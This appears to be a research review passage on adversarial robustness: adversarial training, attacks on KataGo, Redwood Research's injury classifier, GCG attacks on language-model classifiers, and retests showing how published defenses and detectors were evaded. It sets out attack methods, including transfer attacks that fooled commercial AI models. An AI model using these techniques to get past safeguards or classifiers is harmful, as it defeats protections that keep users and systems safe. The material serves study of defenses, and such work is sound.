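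The result still holds if every repair is half as effective as expected, because attacks become half as expensive under the fixed defense too and the ratio doesn't change. But if some repairs work and others don't, the defender divides the budget using the wrong attack surfaces, and the theorem no longer applies.

A bigger difficulty is that repairing a classifier is not much like moving money between edges. Retraining can change every weight at once, and the game model has no equivalent of the legitimate emails that a stricter filter blocks. Barth and colleagues deliberately leave out the contest over individual patches, arguing that, from a security manager's perspective, many small repairs add up to a smooth increase in the attacker's costs.

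The model also assumes a fixed graph, but changing a classifier may create a new weakness. If every repair opens a new route, the spammer can always use one that has no budget yet, so the budget never hinders the attacks. If each new route has an attack surface of 1, the number of rounds the theorem requires grows with the square of the number of routes, and the game never becomes long enough for the guarantee to apply.

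## Controlled experiments: training on the attacks that were found

The defender in Barth and colleagues' model responds to each attack by moving part of a budget. The nearest equivalent for a classifier is to label the attack correctly, add it to the training data and retrain. In adversarial training, designers do this continually, generating new attacks against the model as it learns. CycleRobust is an idealized version of this loop with a perfect attack finder. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) reports that adversarial training and purification, which cleans up an image before the network classifies it, still account for most of the strongest widely adopted results in image recognition.

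### One training step

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write the goal of adversarial training as

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights of the network $f_\theta$, $\delta$ is an alteration from the allowed set $\mathcal{S}$, and $L$ is a loss that is high when the network fails to predict the true class $y$. The attacker solves the maximization inside the brackets, and the designer solves the minimization outside them. The formula resembles robust risk, with a smooth loss in place of a count of errors.

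For example, a linear filter with weights of 3 and −1 on two features flags an email when the weighted sum is above 0. A spam email with a value of 1 for both features scores 2. If the spammer can shift each feature by up to 0.5, the worst alteration has the values 0.5 and 1.5, scores 0 and gets through. One step of ordinary training on the original email (with logistic loss and a learning rate of 1) changes the weights to about 3.12 and −0.88, and the worst alteration then scores 0.24. One step of adversarial training uses the altered email instead, which gives weights of 3.25 and −0.25. The original email then scores 3, and its worst alteration scores 1.25.

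For a deep network, finding the worst alteration is usually intractable, so designers search for a bad one in small steps:

$$\delta^{t}=\mathrm{proj}_{\mathcal{S}}\Big(\delta^{t-1}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta}L(f_\theta(x+\delta^{t-1}),y)\big)\Big)$$

In a common setup for small photographs, the attacker may change each color value of a pixel by up to 8 of 255 levels. The search starts from a random alteration and takes ten steps. Each step moves every color value by 2 levels in the direction that raises the loss, and the projection $\mathrm{proj}_{\mathcal{S}}$ pulls any value more than 8 levels from its original back to that limit. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the resulting image. If the search misses the worst alteration, the network may never learn to withstand it.

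### Results on photographs

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues maintain *RobustBench*, a public ranking of image classifiers. They test each network with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and count an image as correct only if the network withstands all four. The table gives RobustBench's top network for each of three image collections as of May 2026. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, CIFAR-100 has 100, and ImageNet has 1,000 and much larger photographs.

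| Collection | Allowed change per color value | Ordinary training: accuracy without / under attack | Best defended network: accuracy without / under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 94.8% / 0% | 93.7% / 73.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | not listed | 75.2% / 42.7% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 76.5% / 0% | 78.6% / 59.7% |

This is a large improvement over networks that fail on every image. The CIFAR-10 figure has also risen well above 47 percent, the best published result in 2018. But an attacker can still fool the best CIFAR-10 network on about one image in four, with changes that people hardly notice. A stronger attack than AutoAttack could fool it on more.

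The loss of ordinary accuracy looks small in the table partly because the defended networks are larger. Among networks with the same architecture, the loss varies. Robust training lowers the accuracy of a WideResNet-28-10, a common choice for CIFAR-10, from 94.8 to 92.4 percent on images that haven't been attacked, and the network withstands AutoAttack on 67.3 percent of images. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 drops from 76.5 to 64.0 percent and withstands the attacks on 35.0 percent.

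Training on attacks takes much more computation. Bartoldson and colleagues, who trained the leading network for sorting CIFAR-10's tiny pictures into ten classes, estimate that the ten attack steps multiply the computation for each round of weight updates by nine. More training data also helps, so they used an image generator to produce 300 million synthetic pictures, 6,000 times as many as in the original training set. Training took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations.

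To find out whether still more computation would solve the problem, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million images and fitted a formula to the results. For training images as good as real ones, it has the form

$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}+E$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the data. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data grow, but $E$ remains. The fit puts the ceiling at about 90 percent robust accuracy. Getting to human performance would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024. That extrapolates a billionfold beyond the largest network they trained, so the exact number means little, but it makes scaling alone look like a poor plan.

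In a small study, people agreed with the original label on only about 90 percent of the attacked images, because some alterations had changed what the picture showed, so that a horse, for example, no longer looked like one. The set of allowed changes, chosen because it is easy to write down, therefore includes some images on which a network ought to change its answer. No training method can or should reach 100 percent on this test. Removing those images would still leave most of the gap between 74 and 90 percent.

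### A possible reason for the gap

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) suggests a geometric explanation for why the remaining attacks are hard to remove. It considers every kind of image that a network confidently assigns to a class such as "cat", not only photographs of cats. To collect such images, the researchers started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the network was more than 90 percent confident in the class.

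A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 color values. Real photographs of one class vary in only 10 to 20 independent directions, depending on the measure, because most combinations of pixels don't look like anything. By the measure that gives 10 for real photographs, the images that an undefended network classifies as cats vary in about 3,060 directions. These images form a region that fills nearly the whole space, so every photograph of a dog is close to an image that the network classifies as a cat. In a simplified model, the expected squared distance from a random image to the region falls from about 500 to about 50 as the region's dimension rises from very low to the maximum. For comparison, the expected squared distance between two random images is about 512.

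Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 networks and found that the more robust ones accept images from regions with fewer dimensions. Even the most robust accept vastly more images than people do. This is only a correlation, and both properties could have a common cause. But if the extra dimensions do make networks less robust, that would explain why collecting attacks makes slow progress. Each attack is one point in a region that extends in thousands of directions, and training has to shrink the whole region based on those points.

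A designer might instead build a network that resists attacks without training it on any. Habibi and colleagues combined a network of coupled oscillators, whose units pull their neighbors toward consistent states, with a training task in which the network predicts one view of an image from another. The combination withstood a version of AutoAttack for randomized networks on 76.6 percent of CIFAR-10 images. The oscillator network without the prediction task reached 65.0 percent, and an ordinary network trained on the prediction task had almost no resistance.

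That figure isn't comparable with the 73.7 percent in the ranking. Habibi and colleagues' network starts from a random state each time, and Croce and colleagues exclude randomized networks because randomness often hinders the attack without removing the weakness. Their network is also less accurate on unaltered images than the best adversarially trained ones. Habibi and colleagues ran several checks for hidden weaknesses, but the network shouldn't count as a repair until other researchers have attacked it.

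### Attacks of a kind absent from training

Training a network on changes of up to 8 levels per color value exposes it to one kind of attack, but real attackers can choose another. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) built a test for ImageNet classifiers from attacks not used in training, including four newly invented ones. The defenses of the time provided little robustness against these attacks.

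Adversarial training can even make a network worse at handling other changes to an image, including ones that involve no attacker. Croce and colleagues tested networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with heavy artificial fog. A network with ordinary training classified 74 percent of them correctly, while three adversarially trained networks classified 39, 31 and 22 percent. Adversarial training does help on average across many types of image damage. One large adversarially trained network averages 83 percent over all the types in the collection, against 73 percent for the ordinary one, so a designer who tested only the average would overlook the drop on fog.

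Researchers have tried training on several kinds of attack at once, along with new loss functions, larger networks and combinations of networks. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reviews these attempts and concludes that the gains remain limited, and that larger or combined networks take too much computation for practical use. This assessment may be too harsh, since the paper promotes its own approach, but it is consistent with the slow progress in the rankings.

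Repairing one network can also help people attack others. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports an experiment with 36 networks in which attacks designed to fool adversarially trained networks worked on other networks much more often than attacks designed against ordinary ones. Attackers depend on this kind of transfer when they can't inspect their target. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used transfer to fool commercial AI models that interpret images, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They designed the attacks with techniques known for about a decade, using only publicly available networks.

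### Go: a known weakness and three countermeasures

When a repair fails in image experiments, it is hard to tell whether the method is poor or the task is badly defined. The board game Go has fewer such complications because the rules determine who wins, the attacker can only make legal moves, and the best programs play far better than any human. Although a Go program is a player rather than a classifier, its designer also has to use known defeats to build a program that no longer loses in those ways.

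In Go, two players take turns placing stones and capture a group of their opponent's stones by surrounding it completely. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained a second program by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacking program could query KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights.

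The first attacker that Wang and colleagues trained tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game with the attacker ahead. It won 99.9 percent of games against a KataGo that didn't search ahead, and its training used 0.13 percent as much computation as KataGo's. Wang and colleagues then added a hard-coded rule that prevents KataGo from passing while passing could still change the result. No attacker won by that trick again. They repeated the training against the repaired program and found a completely different weakness.

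In the new attack, KataGo builds a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, and does not respond to the attacker surrounding the ring until it is too late to save it. The attacker won more than 97 percent of games, although it otherwise plays so badly that amateurs beat it. Training it took less than 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues also showed that human experts can learn the attack and beat several top programs with it.

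In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways to remove this weakness. People can easily explain to a beginner how to avoid the trap, so a program far stronger than any human should be able to learn this too.

KataGo's developer had already begun the first repair in December 2022, by starting a small share of the program's self-play training games from positions based on the ring attack. The share was 0.08 percent at first and later a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker then never won a game against the repaired program. But after Tseng and colleagues trained the attacker further against that program, it won 92 percent of games. The extra training took 8 percent of the computation spent on the defense, and the attacker needed only a slight variation of its old strategy.

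They also found an unrelated weakness, called the gift attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. The developer added positions from both new attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024. Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker, which used a larger ring and beat the May 2024 version in more than half of their games.

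Their second countermeasure was a simulated arms race. They trained KataGo against the original attacker until its results stopped improving, then trained the attacker against the new KataGo, and continued for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18 percent of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its ability to play normally. With a moderate amount of search, every new version of KataGo beat the attacker it had trained against and all earlier attackers.

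The ninth version still lost to an attacker it had not trained against. This attacker started from an early version of the original attacker and never played the intermediate versions of KataGo. After training with less than 5 percent of the defender's computation, it won 81 percent of games, again by capturing a ring.

The third countermeasure was a different kind of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighborhoods of the board. Its developer had suggested that such a network might learn a rule for judging groups that fails on large ones, so Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program based on a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached roughly the level of the best human players and won two of three games against professionals, but it was still vulnerable to the ring attack. Even the original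 attacker, which had never trained against a vision transformer, won 2.5 percent of games.

Attackers' win rates depended heavily on how many positions the defender examined before each move. Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo already plays at a superhuman level when it examines 64 positions per move.

| Defender | New attacker | Positions examined per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
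| Trained on known positions, December 2023 | gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| Trained on known positions, December 2023 | retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Trained on known positions, May 2024 | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | newly trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | newly trained ring attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | last attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
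| Vision transformer | retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The nine rounds gave the defender some protection. With enough time to examine 4,096 positions per move, it would have lost very few games to the new attacker, and further training didn't help that attacker. But the last attacker in the series, which the defender's ninth version hadn't trained against either, won 42 percent of games against a defender that examined sixteen times as many positions per move. Training that attacker over all nine rounds took 26 percent as much computation as training the defender.

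### Why the Go repairs failed

Tseng and colleagues found it easy to defend against any fixed attack, so KataGo could learn from its defeats. They attribute the failure to two gaps. The first is poor generalization. The attackers used rings of different sizes, in different places and with different stones inside, and a person who knows how to handle one ring can handle all of them. KataGo seems to have learned each variation separately, without forming a general idea of a ring that an opponent can surround.

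The second gap is a lack of diversity in training. A program that plays only against itself meets an opponent with the same blind spots, so it is unlikely to explore positions that both sides misjudge. The arms race added other opponents, but its nine rounds produced nine closely related attacks, because each attacker was developed from the previous one and all of them used rings. Finding these attacks also took 18 times as much computation as defending against them, which limited how many the experiment could include.

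The experiments support this diagnosis but don't prove it. They rule out the convolutional architecture as the sole cause, because the transformer had the same weakness, although a much deeper transformer might do better. They don't show that training on more varied attacks would be enough. Tseng and colleagues think it may be possible to defend a Go program fully by training it on a large enough collection of attacks, and propose building that collection with attack methods that need less compute. They also suggest training against a population of different opponents, or updating the defender while an attacker is learning to exploit it.

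The hard-coded rule against early passing did better than any of the three trained countermeasures at removing the weakness it targeted. Wang and colleagues could write it because they could state exactly when passing is safe. People can also explain the ring trap to a beginner, but nobody in these experiments turned that explanation into a rule for the program.

### A text classifier repaired by hand

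The Go experiments used programs to find the attacks, whereas *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) relied mostly on people. Its classifier takes three sentences of a story and a next sentence proposed by a story-writing program, and predicts whether the new sentence introduces an injury to a character. If it does, the program has to propose another. The researchers treated every injury that the classifier missed as a catastrophe.

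They first trained the classifier on about 166,000 labeled excerpts and then attacked it in three rounds:

1. Contractors wrote injurious sentences by hand that the classifier scored as safe, which gave 1,492 training examples.
2. The language model GPT-3 paraphrased these examples, and the researchers kept 12,514 paraphrases that the classifier scored as safe. Contractors then labeled them and found only 21 percent injurious, so the classifier was right about most of them.
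3. Contractors rewrote excerpts with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the classifier's score. This round added 4,904 examples.

After each round, they retrained the classifier on all the examples collected so far. They removed an equal number of ordinary excerpts each time, so any improvement had to come from the kind of examples, not their number.

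The repaired classifier was harder to fool. Contractors needed 26 minutes on average to find a failure with the tool, up from 13 for the original classifier, and 44 minutes without it, up from 20. Performance on ordinary text stayed the same. On a test set with 2,447 injurious excerpts, the original and final classifiers each missed two. Both also rejected about a quarter of the harmless excerpts. That would be far too many for a spam filter, but it did no noticeable harm here because the program could propose another sentence.

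Ziegler and colleagues also checked whether the repairs had created new weaknesses. They tested the earlier classifiers on the sentences that fooled the final one, and the earlier classifiers nearly always failed too. Most of the remaining weaknesses had therefore been there from the start. By contrast, the patch to the four-word filter created a new problem immediately, because it blocked legitimate mail.

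In September 2022, Redwood Research, which ran the study, concluded in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (Ziegler, posting as dmz, 2022) that the classifier was not robust, and regretted the positive tone of its first announcement. One of its staff had used the tool to get a sentence describing a flagrant injury past the final classifier in about 40 minutes. The sentence began "His eyes exploded, and he died instantly", and the classifier put the probability of an injury at 0.1 percent.

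The follow-up points to problems at several stages of the repair. The classifier had not learned even the attacks it was trained on. At a normal cut-off of 50 percent, it judged more than 99 percent of the held-out rewrites harmless, although most of them described injuries. The experiment had used a cut-off of about 0.2 percent, where small differences in score were enough to catch many of them. Redwood Research blames the small size of the models. KataGo, by contrast, learned the known attacks against it very well and failed only on variations.

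The contractors also collected the wrong kind of failure. They were told to push the classifier's score as low as possible while still describing an injury, so they wrote borderline cases, such as a vague remark about a throat slit the day before. Training on these was unlikely to improve the classifier much on blatant injuries such as exploding eyes. Better instructions would have rewarded contractors for the most blatant injury they could get past the classifier.

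Redwood Research suspects that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier recognizing the contractors' style. Many contractors found a simple trick and used it repeatedly, and the researchers updated the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted rewrites. More frequent updates would have made each trick useless sooner and forced the contractors to find others. The doubled search times came from the same kind of contractors and the same tool as the training data, so they don't show how long an attacker with different habits would need.

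### Whether larger models change the balance

Small models may have been part of the problem, which raises the question of how much larger ones would help. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) trained language models with 7.6 million to about 12 billion weights as classifiers. One task was to recognize spam. The main attack, called GCG, adds ten tokens (words or parts of words) to the end of an email and repeatedly replaces them, using the model's gradients, until the classifier gives the wrong answer.

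Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On the spam task, one model with 6.7 billion weights was easier to attack than another with 124 million. Howe and colleagues then trained the models in rounds. In each round, they attacked the current model, added 200 new attacks to a growing pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples from the pool and the ordinary data. On several tasks, the attack's success rate fell from above 90 percent to below 20 percent in five rounds, and more rounds brought it below 5 percent. Accuracy on ordinary text usually stayed the same or improved, unlike in the image experiments.

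Larger models needed fewer attack examples than smaller ones to become equally robust. But each example took more computation to process, so the larger models needed more computation in total.

The robustness gained from training carried over to some attacks better than others. Models trained against GCG also withstood BEAST, a weaker attack that builds up its added text one token at a time. When Howe and colleagues inserted the GCG tokens near the end of the email rather than at the very end, the large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When the tokens came at the beginning, no model withstood them reliably, even though the email, the attack algorithm and the number of added tokens were the same as before. The classifiers seem to have learned to resist nonsense at the end of an email, much as Redwood Research's classifier may have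 learned its contractors' style.

Howe and colleagues also compared what each side gains from more computation. For each model, they asked how much the attacker must spend to keep a success rate of 2 percent as the designer spends more on adversarial training. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the results follow roughly straight lines, which means that

$$C_{\text{attack}}\;\propto\;C_{\text{training}}^{\,s}$$

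If $s$ were 1, the attacker would have to double its spending whenever the designer did. In all the spam experiments, $s$ was below 1. With an $s$ of 0.5, for example, a designer who spent four times as much would force the attacker to spend only twice as much. For attacks the model had not trained on, $s$ was even lower.

However, larger models started from a better position because attacking them took more computation for the same amount used on defense. If that trend continued, attacking a large enough model would eventually take more computation than defending it. Howe and colleagues present this as a possibility, not a forecast. The evidence comes from models of up to 12 billion weights and one family of attacks. The extrapolation also assumes there is no ceiling, but the image study by Bartoldson and colleagues found one.

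The comparison of exponents also leaves out how often each side has to run its computation. A designer trains the classifier once, whereas the GCG attacker in this study has to run a new search for every email. That favors the designer of a spam filter, since a spammer earns very little per message. It matters less for a classifier that guards against a single disastrous input, because the attacker needs only one successful search.

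## Retesting repaired classifiers

Designers usually test their own countermeasures. Since 2017, other researchers have retested many published defenses and found most of them much weaker than reported or entirely ineffective. Researchers can also compare a repaired classifier with the version it replaces, which can reveal inputs that the old version protected from attack but the new one doesn't.

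### Ten detectors

By 2017, most attempts to classify altered images correctly had failed, and many researchers tried to detect and reject such images instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, retested all ten methods from the first seven papers that proposed detectors. They simulated an attacker who doesn't know a detector exists, one who knows everything about it including its parameters, and one who knows how it works but has to train a substitute to practice on.

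One method trains the network to put altered images in an extra class. On handwritten digits, it caught 98.5 percent of the images from an attacker who didn't know about it, but an attacker with full knowledge got past it every time. Carlini and Wagner also measured how much the second attacker had to change the original image. The average distance from the original rose from 2.05 without the defense to 2.26 with it, or about 10 percent. On small photographs, it rose by less than 5 percent.

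Another method uses a second network as the detector. To attack both networks at once, Carlini and Wagner combined them into a single function with one class more than the original network. The score of the extra class is

$$G(x)_{N+1}=\big(Z_D(x)+1\big)\cdot\max_j Z_F(x)_j$$

where $Z_F(x)_j$ is the original network's score for class $j$ and $Z_D(x)$ is positive when the detector raises an alarm. If the best ordinary class scores 8 and the detector outputs 0.5, the extra class scores 12 and wins. If the detector outputs −0.5, the extra class scores 4 and loses. An ordinary attack that drives this function toward a wrong ordinary class therefore evades the detector too. It worked on every image.

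Five of the ten detectors added no robustness against an attacker with full knowledge, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. Six had already done much worse than their designers believed against a strong attack that wasn't designed to evade them. The detectors had mostly learned to recognize the attacks in use at the time, and Carlini and Wagner concluded that the supposed signs of alteration are not intrinsic to altered images.

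### Obfuscated gradients

Most attacks on neural networks follow the gradient of the network's scores. If a defense makes the gradient useless, these attacks fail even though the network still misclassifies many altered images. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* named this effect.

Suppose a network reads one feature $x$, computes a score of $6-10x$ and answers "cat" if the score is positive. A picture of a cat has $x = 0.52$, and the attacker may raise or lower $x$ by up to 0.2. The attacker sees from the slope of −10 that raising $x$ lowers the score. At $x = 0.72$ the score is −1.2, so the network no longer answers "cat".

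The designer now adds a step that rounds $x$ to the nearest tenth. Every value between 0.45 and 0.55 rounds to 0.5 and gets a score of 1, so the slope there is zero and an attack that follows the slope doesn't move. But 0.72 rounds to 0.7, which still gets a score of −1. The attacker can find this input by computing the scores with the rounding step and the slope without it.

Rounding was a real repair for handwritten digits, but here the steps are so fine that the alteration survives.

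A defense can also hide the gradient by adding randomness, so that the gradient changes with every run. Attackers can respond by averaging it over many runs. Another defense feeds the image through such a long computation that the gradient shrinks to almost zero or becomes extremely large. Attackers can then rewrite the problem in terms of other variables or use an approximate gradient.

In the same 2018 paper, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner retested nine defenses accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. These were all the accepted defenses that claimed, without proof, to withstand an attacker with full knowledge. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh partly, succeeding against it only 45 percent of the time.

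One of the six defenses randomly resized each photograph and added a border of random width. Its designers had called an attack covering many random choices "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over such choices, and the network's accuracy fell from 32.8 percent to zero.

They also list signs that a defense is hiding the gradient:

- An attack that takes one step does better than one that takes many.
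- An attack without access to the network's parameters does better than one with access.
- Some images survive even when the attacker may change them without limit.
- Random search finds successful alterations where the gradient attack finds none.
- Allowing larger changes doesn't make the attack more successful.

These checks can expose a bad test, but passing all of them doesn't prove that a test is good.

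### Thirteen defenses that had faced adaptive attacks

Almost no designers of defenses tested them with adaptive attacks in 2017, but by 2020 nearly all did. Tramèr and colleagues then chose thirteen defenses from leading conferences and found that the designers' adaptive attacks had been too weak in every case. The designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defense and had not adapted it to their own.

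The table gives examples from both retests. The attacker may change each color value by about 8 of 255 levels. The random resizing was tested on ImageNet and the rest on CIFAR-10.

| Defense | Year of retest | Accuracy in designers' test | Accuracy in retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding colors as strings of zeros and ones | 2018 | 50% | 0% |
| The same with adversarial training | 2018 | 80% | 30% |
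| Cleaning up images with a generative model | 2018 | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and borders | 2018 | 32.8% | 0% |
| Keeping only the strongest signals in each layer | 2020 | 13.1% | 0% |
| The same with adversarial training | 2020 | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| A different loss function in training | 2020 | 24% | under 0.5% |
| A group of networks with error-correcting codes | 2020 | 57% | under 5% |

In the last case, the test was weak by accident. The code applied two functions that should largely have canceled out, but rounding errors between them ruined the gradient. The designers had taken the fall in accuracy under larger changes as evidence of real robustness, but they still reported nearly 40 percent accuracy when the attacker could shift every color value by half its range. A shift that large can turn every picture the same gray, and no classifier can sort identical pictures into ten classes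 with that accuracy.

Another of the thirteen was a detector that used how a network's scores react to random noise, and it reportedly caught 71.4 percent of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues altered the attacked image until the network gave it nearly the same scores as an ordinary image of another class. After they also made the scores match when noise was added, the detector caught none of their attacks.

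Adding one of these defenses to adversarial training can make a classifier easier to attack. In 2018, a network with adversarial training alone kept 47 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack, but one that also used the color encoding kept only 30 percent. The encoding hid the gradient and so weakened the attack used in training, and the network never learned to withstand a stronger one. A hidden gradient can weaken the attacks used in testing in the same way.

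### The problem in 2026

Standard sets of attacks such as AutoAttack were meant to make evaluations more reliable. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a type of defense whose robustness AutoAttack greatly overestimates, even though the gradient is usable.

The defense gives every real class a "dummy" partner and trains the network to classify altered images of dogs as "dummy dog". When the network outputs "dummy dog", the system reports "dog". A standard attack tries to make any other class score higher than "dog", and the easiest one to raise is usually "dummy dog". If the final scores are 3 for "dog", 6 for "dummy dog" and 5 for "cat", the attack has raised another class above "dog", but the system still correctly reports "dog".

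Yu and colleagues attack both scores at once. The weight on the real class is

$$\alpha=\frac{1}{1+e^{-c\,(z_{\text{dog}}-z_{\text{dummy dog}})}}$$

and the dummy class gets the rest. With $c = 2$, close to the best value they found for one defense, the scores above give $\alpha$ a value of about 0.002, so the attack works almost entirely on "dummy dog". As the two scores draw level, it divides its effort equally.

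On CIFAR-10, one defense of this type had a robust accuracy of 58.6 percent under AutoAttack and 29.5 percent under the new attack. Robust accuracy for two others fell from 57.2 to 31.3 percent and from 50.2 to 39.8 percent. On the first defense, the new attack beat AutoAttack's result within three steps, whereas AutoAttack takes 4,900. Finding the weakness required someone to notice what the attack should aim at, rather than more computing power.

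Privacy researchers have made the same mistake. In a model inversion attack, the attacker uses a trained face classifier to reconstruct recognizable faces of people in its training data. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Smith, Torp and Breuer, 2026) retested nine defenses against this attack, along with an undefended model and three models trained with common techniques. The only changes to the attack were a different loss function and steps ten times larger. For one defense, the share of reconstructions that a separate classifier matched to the right person rose from 10.5 to 69.2 percent. Across all the models tested on the same collection of faces, the share rose by a factor of 1.16 to 6.59. It rose for the undefended model too, so the standard attack had been weak in general.

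A 2025 retest of twelve defenses for language models also found that adaptive attacks overcame defenses that had looked strong. With these models, it is harder to define what counts as a harmful answer.

### How much the retests prove

All thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues retested failed, but this does not show that every defense fails. They chose defenses that illustrate different ideas and left out those they expected to fail for the same reason as one already chosen. They reported the results for every defense they selected. The 2018 retest comes closer to a complete sample, but it covers only one conference and excludes defenses with proofs.

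A defense can fall short of its designers' claims and still be useful. Tramèr and colleagues aimed to show that accuracy was lower than reported, not to reduce it to zero, and they accept that some of the techniques may help in another form. In most of their cases, though, the defended network was no more robust than an undefended one.

Adversarial training is the main exception. Athalye and colleagues could not push accuracy below the level claimed for it or for a variant in their sample, although the claim for the variant was only about 15 percent accuracy under smaller changes to the input. In a May 2026 review of defenses, Zhang and colleagues still describe adversarial training as robust in practice, but note that it scales poorly to large models. They found no defense that satisfactorily combined scalability, proven guarantees and practical robustness.

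The simulated attackers also differ from real ones in that they usually know every parameter and can run as many steps as they like. To break the network that keeps only its strongest signals, Tramèr and colleagues averaged 20,000 gradients at each of 100 steps, or two million gradients per image. That is too much computation for a spammer, so the defense might have some value against spam. Athalye and colleagues reject this kind of argument, writing that making an attack take ten seconds instead of one doesn't make a defense more robust. A designer who relies on the attack's heavy computation also assumes that nobody will find an attack that needs less.

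Real attackers may also make larger changes than the test allows. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 30 defended image classifiers over a range of change sizes instead of at one fixed limit. When changes were measured by straight-line distance, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defenses moved by at least five places in the ranking as the limit varied. A designer who picks the top defense at the standard limit may therefore pick the wrong one for an attacker with a different limit.

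### Old inputs, new mistakes

A repair that survives its retests and raises a classifier's average robustness may still make the classifier do worse on some inputs. Researchers first studied this problem for ordinary accuracy. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) compared two image classifiers with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. Both classified 78.3 percent of the test images correctly, but on 10.4 percent of the images one was right and the other wrong. If these cases split evenly, replacing one classifier with the other introduces errors on 5.2 percent of the images and corrects errors on as many.

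An input that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong is a negative flip. For $m$ test inputs $x_j$ with true classes $y_j$, the rate is

$$\text{NF}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}\big[\hat y_{\text{old}}(x_j)=y_j\ \text{and}\ \hat y_{\text{new}}(x_j)\neq y_j\big]$$

where $\hat y$ is a model's answer and $\mathbb{1}$ counts 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, extended the idea to attacks. Biggio and Roli, who helped write the 2014 framework, also worked on this paper. A robustness negative flip is an input on which the old model withstood attack and the new one doesn't:

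$$\text{RNF}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}\big[\hat y_{\text{old}}(x'_j)=y_j\ \text{and}\ \hat y_{\text{new}}(x''_j)\neq y_j\big]$$

Here $x'_j$ is the worst allowed alteration the evaluator can find against the old model, and $x''_j$ is the worst against the new one. The evaluator has to attack each model separately.

Consider ten spam emails and two versions of a filter. "Yes" means that the filter catches every allowed alteration of the email.

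| Email | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old filter | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| New filter | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

Robust accuracy rises from 50 to 70 percent. The new filter protects four emails that the old one didn't, but it no longer protects the first two, so the rate of robustness negative flips is 20 percent. If the first email belongs to the largest spam campaign of the month, users will see more spam after the update.

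Replaying the old attacks wouldn't reveal the problem. The designer's list has successful attacks on emails 6 to 10, and the new filter stops four of the five. The list has nothing for emails 1 and 2, because no attack on them worked against the old filter. To find out what an update has broken, a designer therefore has to launch new attacks on inputs that used to be safe.

### Seven networks and their replacements

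Angioni and colleagues measured these flips with seven defended CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. They attacked each network on 2,000 test images and compared all possible replacements. Even when the new network was more robust on average, about 2 to 6 percent of the images became vulnerable.

In the largest loss they list, an update made 126 safe images vulnerable to attack, even though it reduced the overall share of vulnerable images from 41.55 to 40.65 percent. That reduction is a net gain of 18 safe images, so 144 others must have become safe. A bigger upgrade cut the vulnerable share from 44.15 to 36.70 percent but still made 65 safe images vulnerable.

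Some of these flips may not be real. If the attack missed an alteration that would have fooled the old network but found one that fooled the new network, the image counts as a flip even though it was never safe. Angioni and colleagues used a single attack with 50 steps, so this probably happened sometimes, but they don't report how often.

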